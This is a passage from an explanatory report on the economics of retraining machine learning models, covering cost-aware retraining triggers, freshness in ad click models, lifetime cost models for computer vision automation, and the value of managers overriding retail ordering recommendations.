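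*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compared yearly retraining with a trigger over nine years. Yearly retraining reached an average AUROC of 0.661 at a cost of 45 units, and the trigger reached 0.641 at a cost of 12. The figure of 12 is doubtful because the paper lists one retraining at 5 units and two recalibrations at 1 unit each, which add up to 7. At either cost, the trigger is better only if the saving is worth more than 0.02 of AUROC.

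### CARA and the cases that matter

CARA (Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm) assigns a cost to retraining and also takes into account which cases the model has to handle. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives the example of a property firm whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats shift, a change detector may raise an alarm, but retraining would do little to improve the model's answers for those customers.

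CARA estimates the staleness cost by measuring the model's errors on new labelled data, giving more weight to errors on cases similar to current queries. It then subtracts the same measure for the model's training data. One version retrains when the result passes a threshold, another when the running total does, and a third at fixed intervals. Each version uses the settings that gave the lowest total cost on past data.

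The subtraction is a weak point because it compares the model with its own past performance rather than with a new model. If the task gets harder, the subtraction counts the added difficulty as staleness. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis mainly used random forests, which usually make very few errors on their own training data, so even a fairly fresh model could look stale.

They compared CARA with detectors on three real datasets, averaging over a range of retraining prices.

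| | Electricity | Flight delays | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost above best schedule: CARA, threshold | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| Cost above best schedule: ADWIN | 286% | 86% | 74% |
| Cost above best schedule: never retraining | 17% | 141% | 189% |
| Accuracy: CARA, threshold | 68% | 60% | 66% |
| Accuracy: ADWIN | 72% | 62% | 80% |
| Retrainings: CARA, threshold | 2.4 | 27.7 | 16.6 |
| Retrainings: ADWIN | 20.0 | 24.0 | 43.2 |

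On the electricity dataset, never retraining cost much less than following the detector. The abstract says that CARA is also more accurate than the detectors, but one of them, ADWIN, was more accurate than CARA on all three datasets. CARA's savings on the electricity and forest cover datasets came from retraining less and accepting more errors, which is sensible when retraining is expensive. The cost figures also favour CARA because they use its own estimate of staleness instead of the errors the models actually made.

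### When to spend a training budget after a shift

Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift*, study the different question of when a company with a limited average budget should train during each stretch of stable conditions. They assume that conditions change suddenly, stay the same for a random time, and then change again.

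They prove that training at full capacity immediately and then stopping is best for every budget if and only if the expected remaining time of a stretch never grows as the stretch goes on. If it does grow, the company should wait before it starts training, because many stretches will be very short and training for them would be wasted. A stretch that has already lasted a while will probably continue.

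In a simulation, training early cut the average loss by up to 71.8% compared with spending the same budget at a constant rate. The model assumes that the company notices each shift at once and immediately has data from the new conditions. A fraud team that waits weeks for customers to dispute payments can't detect shifts or get new data that quickly, so it would find it hard to train at once even where the theory supports it.

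### Scheduling with late labels

*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (V and Ji, 2026) addresses late labels with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries actions and learns which work best in which circumstances. For each batch of 200 flights, the bandit either waits or updates a model that predicts delays. The bandit's reward rises with the model's F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of delays caught, and falls with computing time and the number of updates.

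The bandit made about nine updates and reached an F1 of 0.21, against 0.17 for updating every ten batches. It updated equally often when labels arrived up to five batches late, and slightly less often when they were ten batches late. V and Ji take this as a sign of robustness.

The underlying model was too poor to support that conclusion. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on delayed and punctual flights, was about 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. About 17.5% of the flights were delayed, so predicting a delay for every flight would give an F1 of about 0.30, better than any policy in the main comparison. F1 rose when labels came ten batches late. Late labels can't do much harm to a model that has learned almost nothing, and the test provides little evidence about when to retrain a useful one.

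*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical way to handle the delay in getting labels. The method separates what a team can know immediately, such as whether an input feed is broken, from what it can know only when labels arrive. The system retrains only if a detector has raised an alarm, enough labels are available and the model has measurably got worse. If there is an alarm but too few labels, it alerts a person and keeps the current model. It also tries each new model on part of the traffic first and goes back to the old one if the new one does worse.

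The results on 13 data streams were mixed. When retraining cost little, frequent retraining did best. At higher costs, the system beat detector-triggered retraining, periodic retraining and no response on four streams, but only within a limited cost range. On most of the streams with artificially added changes, the system retrained before the real shift far less often than a detector did but had a worse overall result, possibly because avoiding false alarms also delayed needed retraining.

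Dropping the trial stage improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams when retraining cost the same as one wrong prediction. That cost is unrealistically low for many companies. In the example at the start, retraining costs as much as 4,000 errors, and a bad update could do far more damage than a short trial.

### Replays instead of live systems

None of these researchers reports results from using their method in a live system. Sadeghian and colleagues used eight real public data streams, and Dasari used real loan and network-security records but added artificial shifts to them. Regol and colleagues used public and artificial data. In their Cash App post, they give no results from the company's own models and don't say whether Cash App uses the method.

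Replaying old data shows fairly well how a schedule affects accuracy, but little about what retraining costs. Regol and colleagues tried a range of prices, which at least shows at which prices the choice of method matters. V and Ji measured computing time and found that the bandit saved about two seconds compared with updating every ten batches. A company that spends $20,000 on an update spends nearly all of it on things other than computing time.

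A company could run the same kind of replay with its own records and prices. It would have to train one model for each past period and test it on every later period. Eight quarters of data would require eight models and 28 tests, which is enough to compare the forecasting method with retraining at a fixed interval and with never retraining. Few of those models would need the validation and deployment work that makes a real update expensive.

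## Advertising models: retraining by the day, the hour and the minute

Large advertising platforms retrain far more often than most companies need to, because their models go out of date quickly and each update is used for so many predictions that it costs very little per prediction. Under the square-root rule, both conditions shorten the best interval between retrainings.

A click model estimates the probability that a person will click on an ad. When advertisers pay per click, the platform can multiply that probability by the advertiser's bid to work out what showing the ad is worth. *On the Factory Floor* (2022), a paper on Google's search ads, gives the example of a search for "yarn for sale", with estimates of 15.3% for one shop's ad and 10.4% for another's. The second shop would have to bid about 47% more per click than the first to win the space. The ad system acts on these estimates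 without human approval, so a bad estimate takes effect immediately.

### Why click models age quickly

Most of a large click model is embedding tables, which hold a row of learned numbers for each user, ad or other item. A new ad's row is untrained, so the model has little information about that ad, however good the rest of the training was. Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* (2019) gives new ads, new users and changing audiences as the reasons for training continuously. *KuaiRecV2* (2026), a benchmark from the video app Kuaishou, reports that performance can drop whenever a new day brings items that were not in the model's training data.

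People's interests change too. Someone who has just bought a tent will probably stop clicking on tents. A model that takes recent clicks and purchases as inputs can adjust to some of these changes without retraining, much as a sales forecast follows recent sales.

### From an ad display to an updated model

Platforms usually train a model on months of stored data and then keep updating it. Pinterest's engineers, in *The Evolution of Embedding Table Optimization and Multi-Epoch Training* (2025), describe starting with 110 days of data and then training on each new day. This is incremental training, in which every update starts from the current weights. Continuous training does the same with a live stream of small batches. A typical pipeline has six steps:

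1. Logging: the platform records each display and the information the model had at that moment. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026), on Yandex Music's recommender, describes storing a cut-off time for the user's history. Without one, the history in a training example might already include the response the model is supposed to predict.
2. Joining: a program matches each click to its display. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, describe how ByteDance does this with a unique key for each request. It keeps recent displays in memory and older ones on disk, because a purchase may follow days later.
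3. Filtering and sampling: the platform removes bots and most of the displays that got no response. Pinterest kept only 5% of displays without a purchase or similar result, according to *On the Practice of Deep Hierarchical Ensemble Network* (2025). If 1% of displays led to a purchase, the sampled data would show about 17%, so predictions from such data need a correction.
4. Updating: the trainer adjusts the weights after each batch. In the embedding tables, only the rows for users and ads in that batch change.
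5. Checking: the platform tests the new version before using it. The system in *Trinity* (2026) accepts an update only if AUROC rises and the ratio of actual to predicted clicks stays within a set tolerance.
6. Release: the training machines send new weights to the servers that choose ads. ByteDance sends changed embedding rows about every minute and the other weights once a day.

A model can lag behind events by longer than its release interval. Yandex Music releases new weights every 10 minutes, but the median time from a listening event to a model trained on it is 45 minutes. The system waits at least 15 minutes to see how the listener responds, and the other steps add to the delay.

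Published schedules range from seconds to a week. Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) reports that the delay in updating the company's recommendation models was three to six hours in 2021–2022 and about a minute from 2024. *Ekko*, by Sima, Fu and colleagues, reports that Tencent reduced its delay to 2.4 seconds. Snap updates one model weekly. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) explains that this model learns from completed experiments, so there would be little new to learn every minute.

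### Measuring the value of freshness

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) measures how accurately models predict clicks as they age. Facebook's researchers trained models on one day's data and tested them on the days that followed. They used normalised entropy, which is the penalty for a model's wrong probabilities divided by the penalty for always predicting the average click rate, so lower is better. Retraining daily instead of weekly reduced it by about 1%.

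In 2022, Liu and colleagues tested shorter intervals on seven days of public ad data from the company Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days, then updated it at different intervals over the last two and compared it with a version they left unchanged.

| Update interval | Updates in two days | AUROC | Gain over unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 10 | 0.7966 | 0.0024 |
| 1 hour | 50 | 0.7978 | 0.0034 |
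| 30 minutes | 100 | 0.7980 | 0.0037 |

Ten updates gave about two-thirds of the benefit of a hundred. Accuracy improved each time the interval was shortened, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it should be as short as possible. But going from an hour to 30 minutes raised accuracy by only 0.0002. The simulation let the model learn from every click as soon as each period ended, so a real pipeline that waits 15 minutes for a response would probably gain even less from the shortest interval.

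In ByteDance's live test on an advertising model, AUROC was 14% to 18% higher each day for a week, while the simulated gain was under 0.5%. Freshness alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. The batch-trained model may have been very old, so the result is poor evidence for choosing between hourly and minute-by-minute retraining.

Meta found a faster decline than Facebook had ten years earlier. *QuickUpdate* (Matam, Ramezani and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of Meta's large models was more than 0.6% less accurate than a fully updated version when its updates arrived seven hours late.

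Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) found a slower decline in a large ad bidding system, described in their November paper *X-split Argus*. They froze a model's weights but kept feeding it each user's latest history. Its advantage over the production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points of normalised entropy a day, measured up to four days after the freeze. Comparing the two systems on the same day largely removes the effect of changes in how hard clicks are to predict. A similar version of the model started with an advantage of 0.81%, which would last about 16 days at that rate.

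The two papers use different measures, so the exact difference in how fast Meta's model degraded can't be calculated from them. One likely reason for a gap is that fresh histories gave the frozen model much of the recent information that another model would have to learn through its weights. Ploshkin and colleagues chose to retrain daily on the last three days of data, which leaves the model one to two days behind. They think more frequent updates could help further, but a large advertising system can still run without minute-by-minute updates in late 2026.

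The weights matter more over longer periods. In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026), a model six months out of date gained 3.40 points less than the freshest version. The system also stores a summary of each user's history and refreshes it only when the user clicks on an ad. This provides most of the benefit of refreshing it after every event, with much less computation.

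### Purchases that come days later

A click usually comes soon after an ad is displayed, but a conversion, such as a purchase or a sign-up, may take days. Until then, the data don't distinguish a future buyer from someone who will never buy. An advertiser who wants sales needs a model that predicts conversions, and its training labels can't be both complete and fresh.

Suppose 100,000 people click on an ad and 2,000 eventually buy, half within a day and the rest within a week. A model trained after one day has data on only 1,000 purchases, so it estimates a conversion rate of 1% instead of 2%. If the platform bases its bids on that estimate, it will bid half as much as it should. After a week, every click could be labeled correctly, but the newest training example would then be a week old.

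*DMRL* (2026) lists several ways to account for late purchases, including correcting the labels and modelling the time since the click. In the example, 99,000 people have not bought after a day, but 1,000 of them still will. The platform can label each of the 99,000 as about 0.01 instead of zero, which brings the estimate back to 2%.

This correction assumes that buyers take as long to purchase as they did before. If only 40% of purchases now come on the first day, the model's data include 800 of them and the corrected estimate is 1.8%, even though the true rate hasn't changed. Platforms can also predict purchases from earlier signs, such as what people do just after clicking, but the relationship between those signs and purchases can change too.

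### What frequent updates cost

Recommendation models, including those that choose ads, take more than half of the computing Meta uses to train machine learning models and more than 80% of what it uses for predictions, according to Matam and colleagues. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also puts the training share at over half, but puts the prediction share at 60%. Both papers cite earlier work for these shares, which may be lower now that Meta trains large language models. The shares also include experiments and initial training, so the share used to keep models up to date must be smaller.

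A continuously trained model processes each new example once, whether the platform releases its weights every hour or every minute, so more frequent releases add little to the computing needed for training. The extra work is mainly moving and checking the weights. In Ploshkin and colleagues' system, even daily retraining took little computing compared with answering roughly a hundred thousand requests a second.

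Training can still be expensive when the model is large and the deadline is tight. *TBGRecall* (2025), a paper on product recommendations at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, compares three ways to train the same model. The hit rate is the share of the items a user later chose that were among the model's 4,000 suggestions.

| Training method | Processors | Hours per day of data | Processor-hours | Hit rate |
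|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, without the latest data | 128 | 120 | 15,360 | 23.76% |
| Daily update on all users | 1,280 | 16 | 20,480 | 29.76% |
| Daily update on a tenth of users | 128 | 11 | 1,408 | 29.45% |

The method that uses the least computing trains on the last ten days of data from one-tenth of users, then moves to another tenth the next day. It gets nearly all the benefit of fresh data using about a fifteenth of the computing that a full daily update needs. It does this by leaving some users' data until later while keeping the model up to date.

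Moving the weights to the prediction servers is harder. Yu and colleagues calculate that sending 20 terabytes, a tenth of a very large model, takes more than 26 minutes over a fast data-centre connection. At Meta, 58% of one model changed within ten minutes, so sending every change at that interval would transfer about three and a half times the whole model each hour. Matam and colleagues instead send the most important changes often and the complete model occasionally, which made the average update more than 13 times smaller with little loss of accuracy. Yu and colleagues avoid much of the transfer by training small corrections on the prediction servers, whose ordinary processors were at most about 20% busy.

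Storage adds to the cost of retraining. A year of training data for Meta's ads takes up exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes), according to *Memento* (2026). Training also needs regular backups in case a machine fails, and Gao, Acharya and colleagues, also at Meta, found frequent full backups of multi-terabyte models impractical. ByteDance cut its backups to one a day and saw almost no loss of quality. With daily backups, a machine failure can erase a day of learning, but only in the small part of the model stored on that machine.

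### Learning from broken data

When a model retrains every minute, each update can train it on data corrupted by a software fault. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found in *Moving Fast With Broken Data* that new batches of training data almost always contain some corrupted inputs. The platform therefore has to stop training often enough to avoid releasing bad models, but not at every fault, or its models will go stale.

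A corrupted input can also affect later training data through feedback. If a fault records every user's age as zero, for example, the model learns the wrong relationship between age and clicks and chooses different ads, and people's responses to those ads become the next training data. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) describes this feedback in Meta's advertising models, where one corrupted input can change the other inputs, the labels and the relationship between them.

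Meta tests new versions of its models on held-out data before they serve any ads, and reports that this reduced corrupted versions by 74% in two years (Meta, 2024). The test covers more than 90% of its ad ranking models. It may miss faults that affect the held-out and training data in the same way, so Meta also monitors inputs and labels.

A fast retraining schedule leaves too little time for thorough checks. At Meta, a careful release involves tens of minutes of testing, then 15 minutes on a tenth of the servers. For the fastest releases, Meta runs only basic checks and relies on spotting failures quickly and going back to an older version. It accepts this for some models because it assumes that failures are rare and do less damage than slower updates would.

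Going back to an older version is only a temporary fix, because Meta (2023) warns that it will deteriorate too. Engineers still have to find the fault and remove its effects from the model in training, or they will return in the next release. This is harder when hundreds of engineers are constantly changing the models, as *Experimenting with AI-Driven Systems* (Lees and Martin Montull, 2025) describes at Meta. Someone has to be on call at all hours. Six engineers at $300,000 each would cost $1.8 million a year, regardless of how many decisions their models make.

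### Why tiny gains can pay

Pinterest's engineers found that a gain of about 0.1% in AUROC tended to come with a measurable fall in what advertisers pay for each result. Ploshkin and colleagues' model improved normalised entropy by 0.81% in tests on past data. In a live test, the same design raised the value of advertisers' conversions by 4.65% for the same budget, nearly six times the percentage gain in the earlier tests. If the same ratio applied as a model ages, each day without retraining would reduce the value that ads generate by about 0.3%. This is a rough guess, because a better design and a fresher model may affect sales differently.

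With that loss and a cost of $5,000 per run, the square-root rule gives very different retraining schedules for a platform and for a small shop that runs its own model.

| | Platform | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Value from ads, per day | $10 million | $1,000 |
| Added loss for each day of staleness | $30,000 a day | $3 a day |
| Best interval | 14 hours | 58 days |
| Retraining and staleness, as a share of value | 0.17% | 17% |

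The shop's figures are based on a steady decline over two months, but the decline may not be steady. Even the best schedule would cost the shop about a sixth of the value of its ads, so the shop would probably do better with a simpler model or one that an advertising platform maintains. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) gives energy use as another reason to retrain less often where the business allows it.

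The shop would also struggle to find out whether retraining had helped. To detect a 0.1% relative rise in a click rate of 1%, a standard test needs about 1.6 billion ad displays in each of two groups. A platform that shows a billion ads a day could finish the test in a little over three days, while a shop that shows 10,000 a day would need more than 800 years.

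## What one vision model per task costs over five years

A dedicated model would cost more than it is worth for most visual work in American firms. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, January 2024) compared the lifetime cost of a separate computer vision system for each task with the pay of the people who now do that task. It estimated that automation would be worth the cost for tasks that account for only 23% of that pay.

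The estimate covers 414 tasks that involve judging something by eye, such as inspecting products for defects. A firm fine-tunes an existing general vision model, which means training it further on images from the firm's own task. The system has to be as accurate as an acceptable worker, so the firm chooses between them on cost.

### The cost equation

The total cost, in today's money, is

B + D + T + the sum over years t = 0 to L − 1 of [(M + K × D) / (1 + d)^t + (R + K × T) / ((1 + d)(1 + m))^t]

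- B is the engineering cost of building the system, $1,765,000.
- D is the cost of collecting and labelling the training images.
- T is the computing cost of training.
- M is the engineering cost of maintenance, $242,840 a year.
- R is the yearly computing cost of running the system.
- K is the number of retrainings a year. The base case has one, and each needs about as much data and computing as the first training.
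- L is the system's life, five years.
- d is the discount rate of 5%, which makes later costs count for less.
- m is the yearly fall in the price of computing, 22%.

Both engineering figures come from a single IBM project. Six IBM engineers, at $40,000 a month each, and four of the client's engineers worked on it for six months. Maintenance then took 30% of four engineers' time. The project forecast demand and did not involve images, but Svanberg and colleagues use its costs for every task.

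Running the system costs very little by comparison. The estimate includes one hour of computing, at about $0.40, for every hour of human work replaced. A worker earning $48,000 a year costs about $35 an hour with benefits.

### A bakery and its minimum viable scale

Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Checking that ingredients haven't spoiled makes up about 6% of their work. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, which is worth roughly $64,000 over five years at a 5% discount rate. Engineering alone would cost about $2.9 million, 45 times as much. The full model also includes the bakers' benefits, which raises the five-year saving to about $95,000, still far below the engineering cost.

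The minimum viable scale is the amount of work at which the system's average cost equals the cost of human labour; below it, human labour is cheaper. This minimum exists because most of the system's costs are the same for five bakers as for 500, while labour costs rise with each baker. Counting employee benefits, a company would need about 150 such bakers to cover the engineering costs alone.

### The price of accuracy

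The number of training images comes from a formula in Thompson, Fleming and colleagues (2024), in *A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems*. For a fine-tuned model that sorts images into classes, it is

log10(error) = −0.813 − 0.123 × log10(images) + 0.609 × complexity

Complexity runs from near 0 for an easy task to 1 for one as hard as sorting images into 1,000 equally common classes. Because the coefficient on images is so small, halving the error takes about 280 times as many images. For an even choice between two classes, with images at $0.63 each (the price in an example by Thompson and colleagues), the formula gives these costs:

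| Required accuracy | Images | Cost of images |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 600 | $400 |
| 96% | 180,000 | $110,000 |
| 98% | 50 million | $31 million |
| 99% | 14 billion | $9 billion |

The bottom rows are hard to believe. One of the test cases in the same paper, an IBM project of about this complexity, reached 99% accuracy with 61,000 images. The formula had predicted 95%. Another test went wrong in the opposite direction, with an actual error of 45% against a predicted 1%. (The formula gives about 10% for that case, so the 1% is probably a misprint.)

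Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge that about 40% of their tasks need an accuracy above 95%, where they had no data to fit the formula. They report in one place that other published curves give similar results, but in another that the choice of curve can matter more. If the formula overstates the cost of high accuracy, as the IBM project suggests, the 23% estimate is too low.

Accuracy can also be a misleading target. The worked example in Thompson and colleagues' paper costs $103,000 and aims for 96.5% accuracy, but 50,000 of its 51,000 existing images belong to one class. A system that assigned every image to that class would be useless, yet it would be right on 98% of those images.

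### What firms would automate

About 36% of jobs in American businesses outside farming include at least one task that a vision system could technically do, but these tasks account for only 1.6% of all pay, which Svanberg and colleagues call exposed pay. The 23% of exposed pay that is worth automating is therefore about 0.4% of all pay. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

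They then changed one assumption at a time. They varied engineering costs from a fifth of the base case to double, and data prices from half to double. They also lowered and raised the required accuracy, so that a task needing 92% would need about 85% or 96%. These three assumptions mattered most, but none raised the share worth automating above 33%. The retraining schedule, which ranged from never to every two months, mattered less, as did the system's life and the price of computing. In an earlier version of the work, *The Economic Advantage of Computer Vision Over Human Labor*, Svanberg (2023) had named data as the main driver of development costs.

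The share changes only gradually with cost because firms differ so much in size. A system would have to cost less than $1,000 to be worthwhile for some tasks but could cost more than $100 million for others, so doubling the cost changes the decision for only a small part of the pay. Doubling the value of every system, which has the same effect as halving its cost, raised the share from 23% to 30%.

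### Retraining a fast-changing task

For a single task, the retraining schedule can matter a great deal. Suppose the first round of data costs $93,423 and the first training run $9,611, as in Thompson and colleagues' example. The cost equation then gives these five-year costs, in thousands of dollars:

| | Never retrained | Every year | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 1,765 | 1,765 | 1,765 |
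| Maintenance | 1,104 | 1,104 | 1,104 |
| First data and training | 103 | 103 | 103 |
| Data for retraining | 0 | 425 | 2,548 |
| Computing for retraining | 0 | 31 | 187 |
| Total before running costs | 2,972 | 3,428 | 5,707 |
| Full-time jobs needed to break even | 9.5 | 10.9 | 18.2 |

The last row assumes a baker's wage with benefits. Retraining every two months instead of once a year raises the minimum viable scale by two-thirds, almost entirely because of data costs. For many other tasks, the retraining schedule hardly affects the decision. If 600 images are enough, new data costs very little, and if the task needs 50 million, the system is usually too expensive even without retraining.

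The sensitivity test also leaves out two costs that matter for fast-changing tasks. It assigns no cost to staleness, so a system that nobody retrains for five years is worth as much in its last year as in its first. It holds maintenance costs at $242,840 whether the team retrains the system six times a year or never, although someone has to validate every update. The test shows that the data and computing costs of retraining rarely determine whether automation pays, but not that firms can safely retrain less often.

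A fast-changing task could still be cheap to automate if its labels are free. Advertising platforms can retrain their models by the minute because users label the data by clicking or not clicking. A factory that changes its products every month would have to keep paying people to label new images, so automation could be a much worse investment for it than for the average firm.

### What cheaper engineering would change

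AI coding agents could reduce engineering costs, and Svanberg and colleagues' low-cost case gives an idea of the effect. In this case, Svanberg and colleagues assume that two engineers build the system in six months for $165,000 and then maintain it for $122,840 a year, with free data and computing. The share of exposed pay worth automating then rises to 49%.

Over five years, this system costs about $723,000, of which $558,000 is maintenance. Agents that only made it cheaper to build would therefore leave most of that cost unchanged. For the bakery, even a system that cost nothing to build would have to cost less than about $21,000 a year to maintain to be worthwhile.

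Cheaper engineering alone would also achieve less than the low-cost case, which assumes free data. When Svanberg and colleagues cut engineering costs by 80% and left data prices unchanged, the share reached at most 33%. To raise it much further, agents would also have to reduce the cost of collecting and labelling images. But a general model that can label the images reliably may be able to do the task itself, so the firm might not need a dedicated model.

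### When partial automation is cheapest

Svanberg and colleagues assume that a system either takes over a whole task or isn't worth building. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a successor published in March 2026, lets firms buy a less accurate system and keep people for the rest of the work. The firm chooses the accuracy a that minimises

labour cost × [1 − δ × r(a)] + cost of a system with accuracy a

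Here δ is the visual part of the task, and r(a) is the share of that part the system saves. Inspecting a truck, for example, also involves listening to the engine, which a vision system can't do.

To calculate r, Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

r = (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty after the system's output) / (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty acceptable at the end)

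If an animal could belong to any of eight equally likely species, a zoologist needs three yes-or-no questions to identify it. If the system narrows the choice to two species, only one question remains, so the system has saved two-thirds of the work, assuming the zoologist must be certain.

This assumes that working time is proportional to the remaining uncertainty. Psychologists have found that people take longer to choose when there are more options, but many of those experiments measured quick reactions. A zoologist with a shortlist of two still has to open the photograph and find the animal, so the real saving is probably smaller.

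Li and colleagues fine-tuned a vision model in 80 set-ups to see how uncertainty falls with more data, more training and a larger model. Their fitted curve implies that a small system trained on 25,000 images saves 80% of the work when there are two classes, and 35% when there are 500. With four times the images and about 100 times the training computation, the savings rise to 91% and 75%. (These figures appear to treat complete certainty as the goal, so the savings would be higher for tasks that tolerate some errors.)

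As a system automates more of a task, further accuracy costs more and less labour remains to be saved. The hypothetical example below, in millions of dollars over five years, shows how partial automation can therefore be the cheapest choice for one firm but not for ten firms that share a system.

| Visual work saved | Cost of system | Total for one firm with $6 million of visual work | Total for ten such firms sharing it |
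|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.0 | 60.0 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 16.0 |
| 90% | 4.3 | 4.9 | 10.3 |
| 100% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

For one firm, automating the last 10% of the work would cost $2.2 million and save $0.6 million in pay. Full automation would cost the firm more than having no system. Ten firms together would save $6 million from the same improvement, so full automation is the cheapest option for them.

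In Li and colleagues' results for single firms, 10.8% of exposed pay is worth automating, 8.4% partially and 2.4% fully. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small.

The calculation doesn't specify who makes the final decision. A system that saves 80% of a radiologist's work might clear the normal scans autonomously and pass on the rest, or it might only advise, suggesting a shortlist for every scan. Li and colleagues' model assigns both systems the same value, although a mistake is much less likely to be caught when the system clears a scan by itself.

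### Why one study finds 23% and the other 11%

The two studies count different things and make different assumptions about cost, so the lower figure doesn't mean that vision systems became less worthwhile between 2024 and 2026.

| | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Building | $1,765,000 | $2,144,475 |
| Maintenance per year | $242,840 | $295,123 |
| Retraining | Once a year | Six times a year, with new data |
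| Required accuracy | The worst that would let a worker keep the task | What workers typically achieve |
| Pay counted | The whole task | Only the visual part |
| Choices | Full automation or none | Full, partial or none |
| Worth automating in single firms | 23% | 10.8% |

The higher engineering costs are the same IBM figures adjusted for wage growth. Retraining probably matters more, since over five years a firm in Li and colleagues' model buys its training data 31 times, compared with six times in the earlier model. Counting only the visual part of each task also reduces the saving from each system but not its engineering cost.

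The option of partial automation, by contrast, tends to raise Li and colleagues' figure, because it makes systems worthwhile for some tasks where full automation would cost too much. Without that option, the figure would probably be even lower, though not necessarily as low as 2.4%, because some firms that prefer partial automation would choose full automation over none. The two studies also use different formulas for the cost of accuracy, and neither paper shows how much each difference contributes to the gap.

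### One provider for many firms

Both studies find that sharing systems matters far more than any of the cost assumptions. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that 88% of exposed pay would be worth automating if a single system did each task for the whole American economy. Li and colleagues estimate 99.6%, or 96.7% if each system served only one group of related industries.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results support this for firms that build their own systems. When the whole economy shares one system per task, however, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 percentage points. If shared systems spread, partial automation could therefore be temporary.

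The figures for shared systems are best read as upper limits. The curve that Li and colleagues fitted allows uncertainty to fall to zero and even below with enough data and computing, which is impossible and may make full automation look too easy at large scale. They warn against using the curve far outside the range they tested.

Providers also have to find customers and get access to their data. One manufacturer in Svanberg and colleagues' case studies wanted to identify its broken parts from customers' photographs, and no outside provider is likely to have enough images of those parts. Svanberg and colleagues also simulated gradual growth in the number of firms sharing a system. At 20% growth a year, much of the work became worth automating within a decade, but at 5%, reaching the full potential took several decades.

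The cost per bakery depends heavily on whether one model works for all of them. If a provider serves 100 similar bakeries with the $3.4 million system that is retrained yearly, each bakery's share is about $34,000, well below the $95,000 it would save. But if flour and lighting differ so much that each bakery needs its own images and retraining, the bakeries can share only the engineering. The cost per bakery then rises to about $590,000, and checking the ingredients by eye is once again cheaper.

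## Retail ordering and pricing: recommendations that managers can override

Under the cost model for partial automation, a system that acts and one that only advises have the same value if they save the same amount of work. In practice, people who can overrule a system correct some of its mistakes, add mistakes of their own and spend time on both. Retail is a good place to measure the net effect of overrides, because shops make thousands of similar decisions a week and soon find out what each one earned.

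### What an override has to earn

The value of each arrangement is

recommendation-only = model's value + (number of overrides × average gain per override) − cost of review and delay

autonomous = model's value − cost of errors that nobody catches

The model's value is what its decisions would earn in normal conditions. The gain from an override is negative if the person's choice does worse than the model's.

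Suppose a model places 1,000 orders worth $10 each and managers override 20% of them. Of those overrides, 30% gain $8 and 70% lose $5. Checking costs $0.50 an order.

| | Autonomous | Recommendation-only |
|---|---|---|
| Model's orders | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 60 good overrides | – | +$480 |
| 140 bad overrides | – | −$700 |
| Checking 1,000 orders | – | −$500 |
| Total | $10,000 | $9,280 |

The checking costs more than twice as much as the poor judgement. Overrides would break even if about 38% of them were good, but 58% would have to be good to cover the cost of checking as well, so managers could be right more than half the time and still lose the company money.

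Letting managers override the model works partly as insurance against distribution shift, and in this example it costs $720 per 1,000 orders while conditions are stable. If conditions change and the model loses $6 on some orders, but managers catch every one, the autonomous system falls behind once the shift affects more than 120 orders, or 12%, because 120 losses of $6 add up to $720. If managers catch only half of the errors, the threshold rises to 24%.

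A company can easily record how often managers override recommendations and how long this takes them. The gain per override is harder to measure, because nobody sees what the recommended order would have earned. Comparing overridden orders with the rest doesn't solve this, since managers tend to override the unusual ones. The best evidence comes from companies that ignored some overrides at random.

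### Car parts: a loss in 2020 and a gain in 2025

Kesavan and Kushwaha published an experiment in 2020 at a car-parts retailer whose software flagged products for removal from particular stores. The retailer's merchants, who choose which products to sell, could keep them anyway. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software's recommendations in roughly 15% of the stores and the merchants' decisions in the others. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

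The merchants did better than the software on growth-stage products, which had little sales history. They did worse on mature and declining products, where the software had years of data and the parts the merchants kept often had few sales.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found an average effect in the opposite direction. At an American car-parts chain, profit was 4.92% higher when merchants could adjust the demand forecasts than when they couldn't. These merchants changed an input, and the algorithm still calculated how much to stock. In the 2020 experiment, merchants overrode the final decision, and only for products that the software had already recommended removing. Either difference could explain the opposite results, but the two experiments can't separate their effects.

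An adjustment also has to clear a higher bar than one might expect. Call the algorithm's forecast error ε and the merchant's change η. If the average change is close to zero, the adjustment makes the errors less variable only when

cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η)

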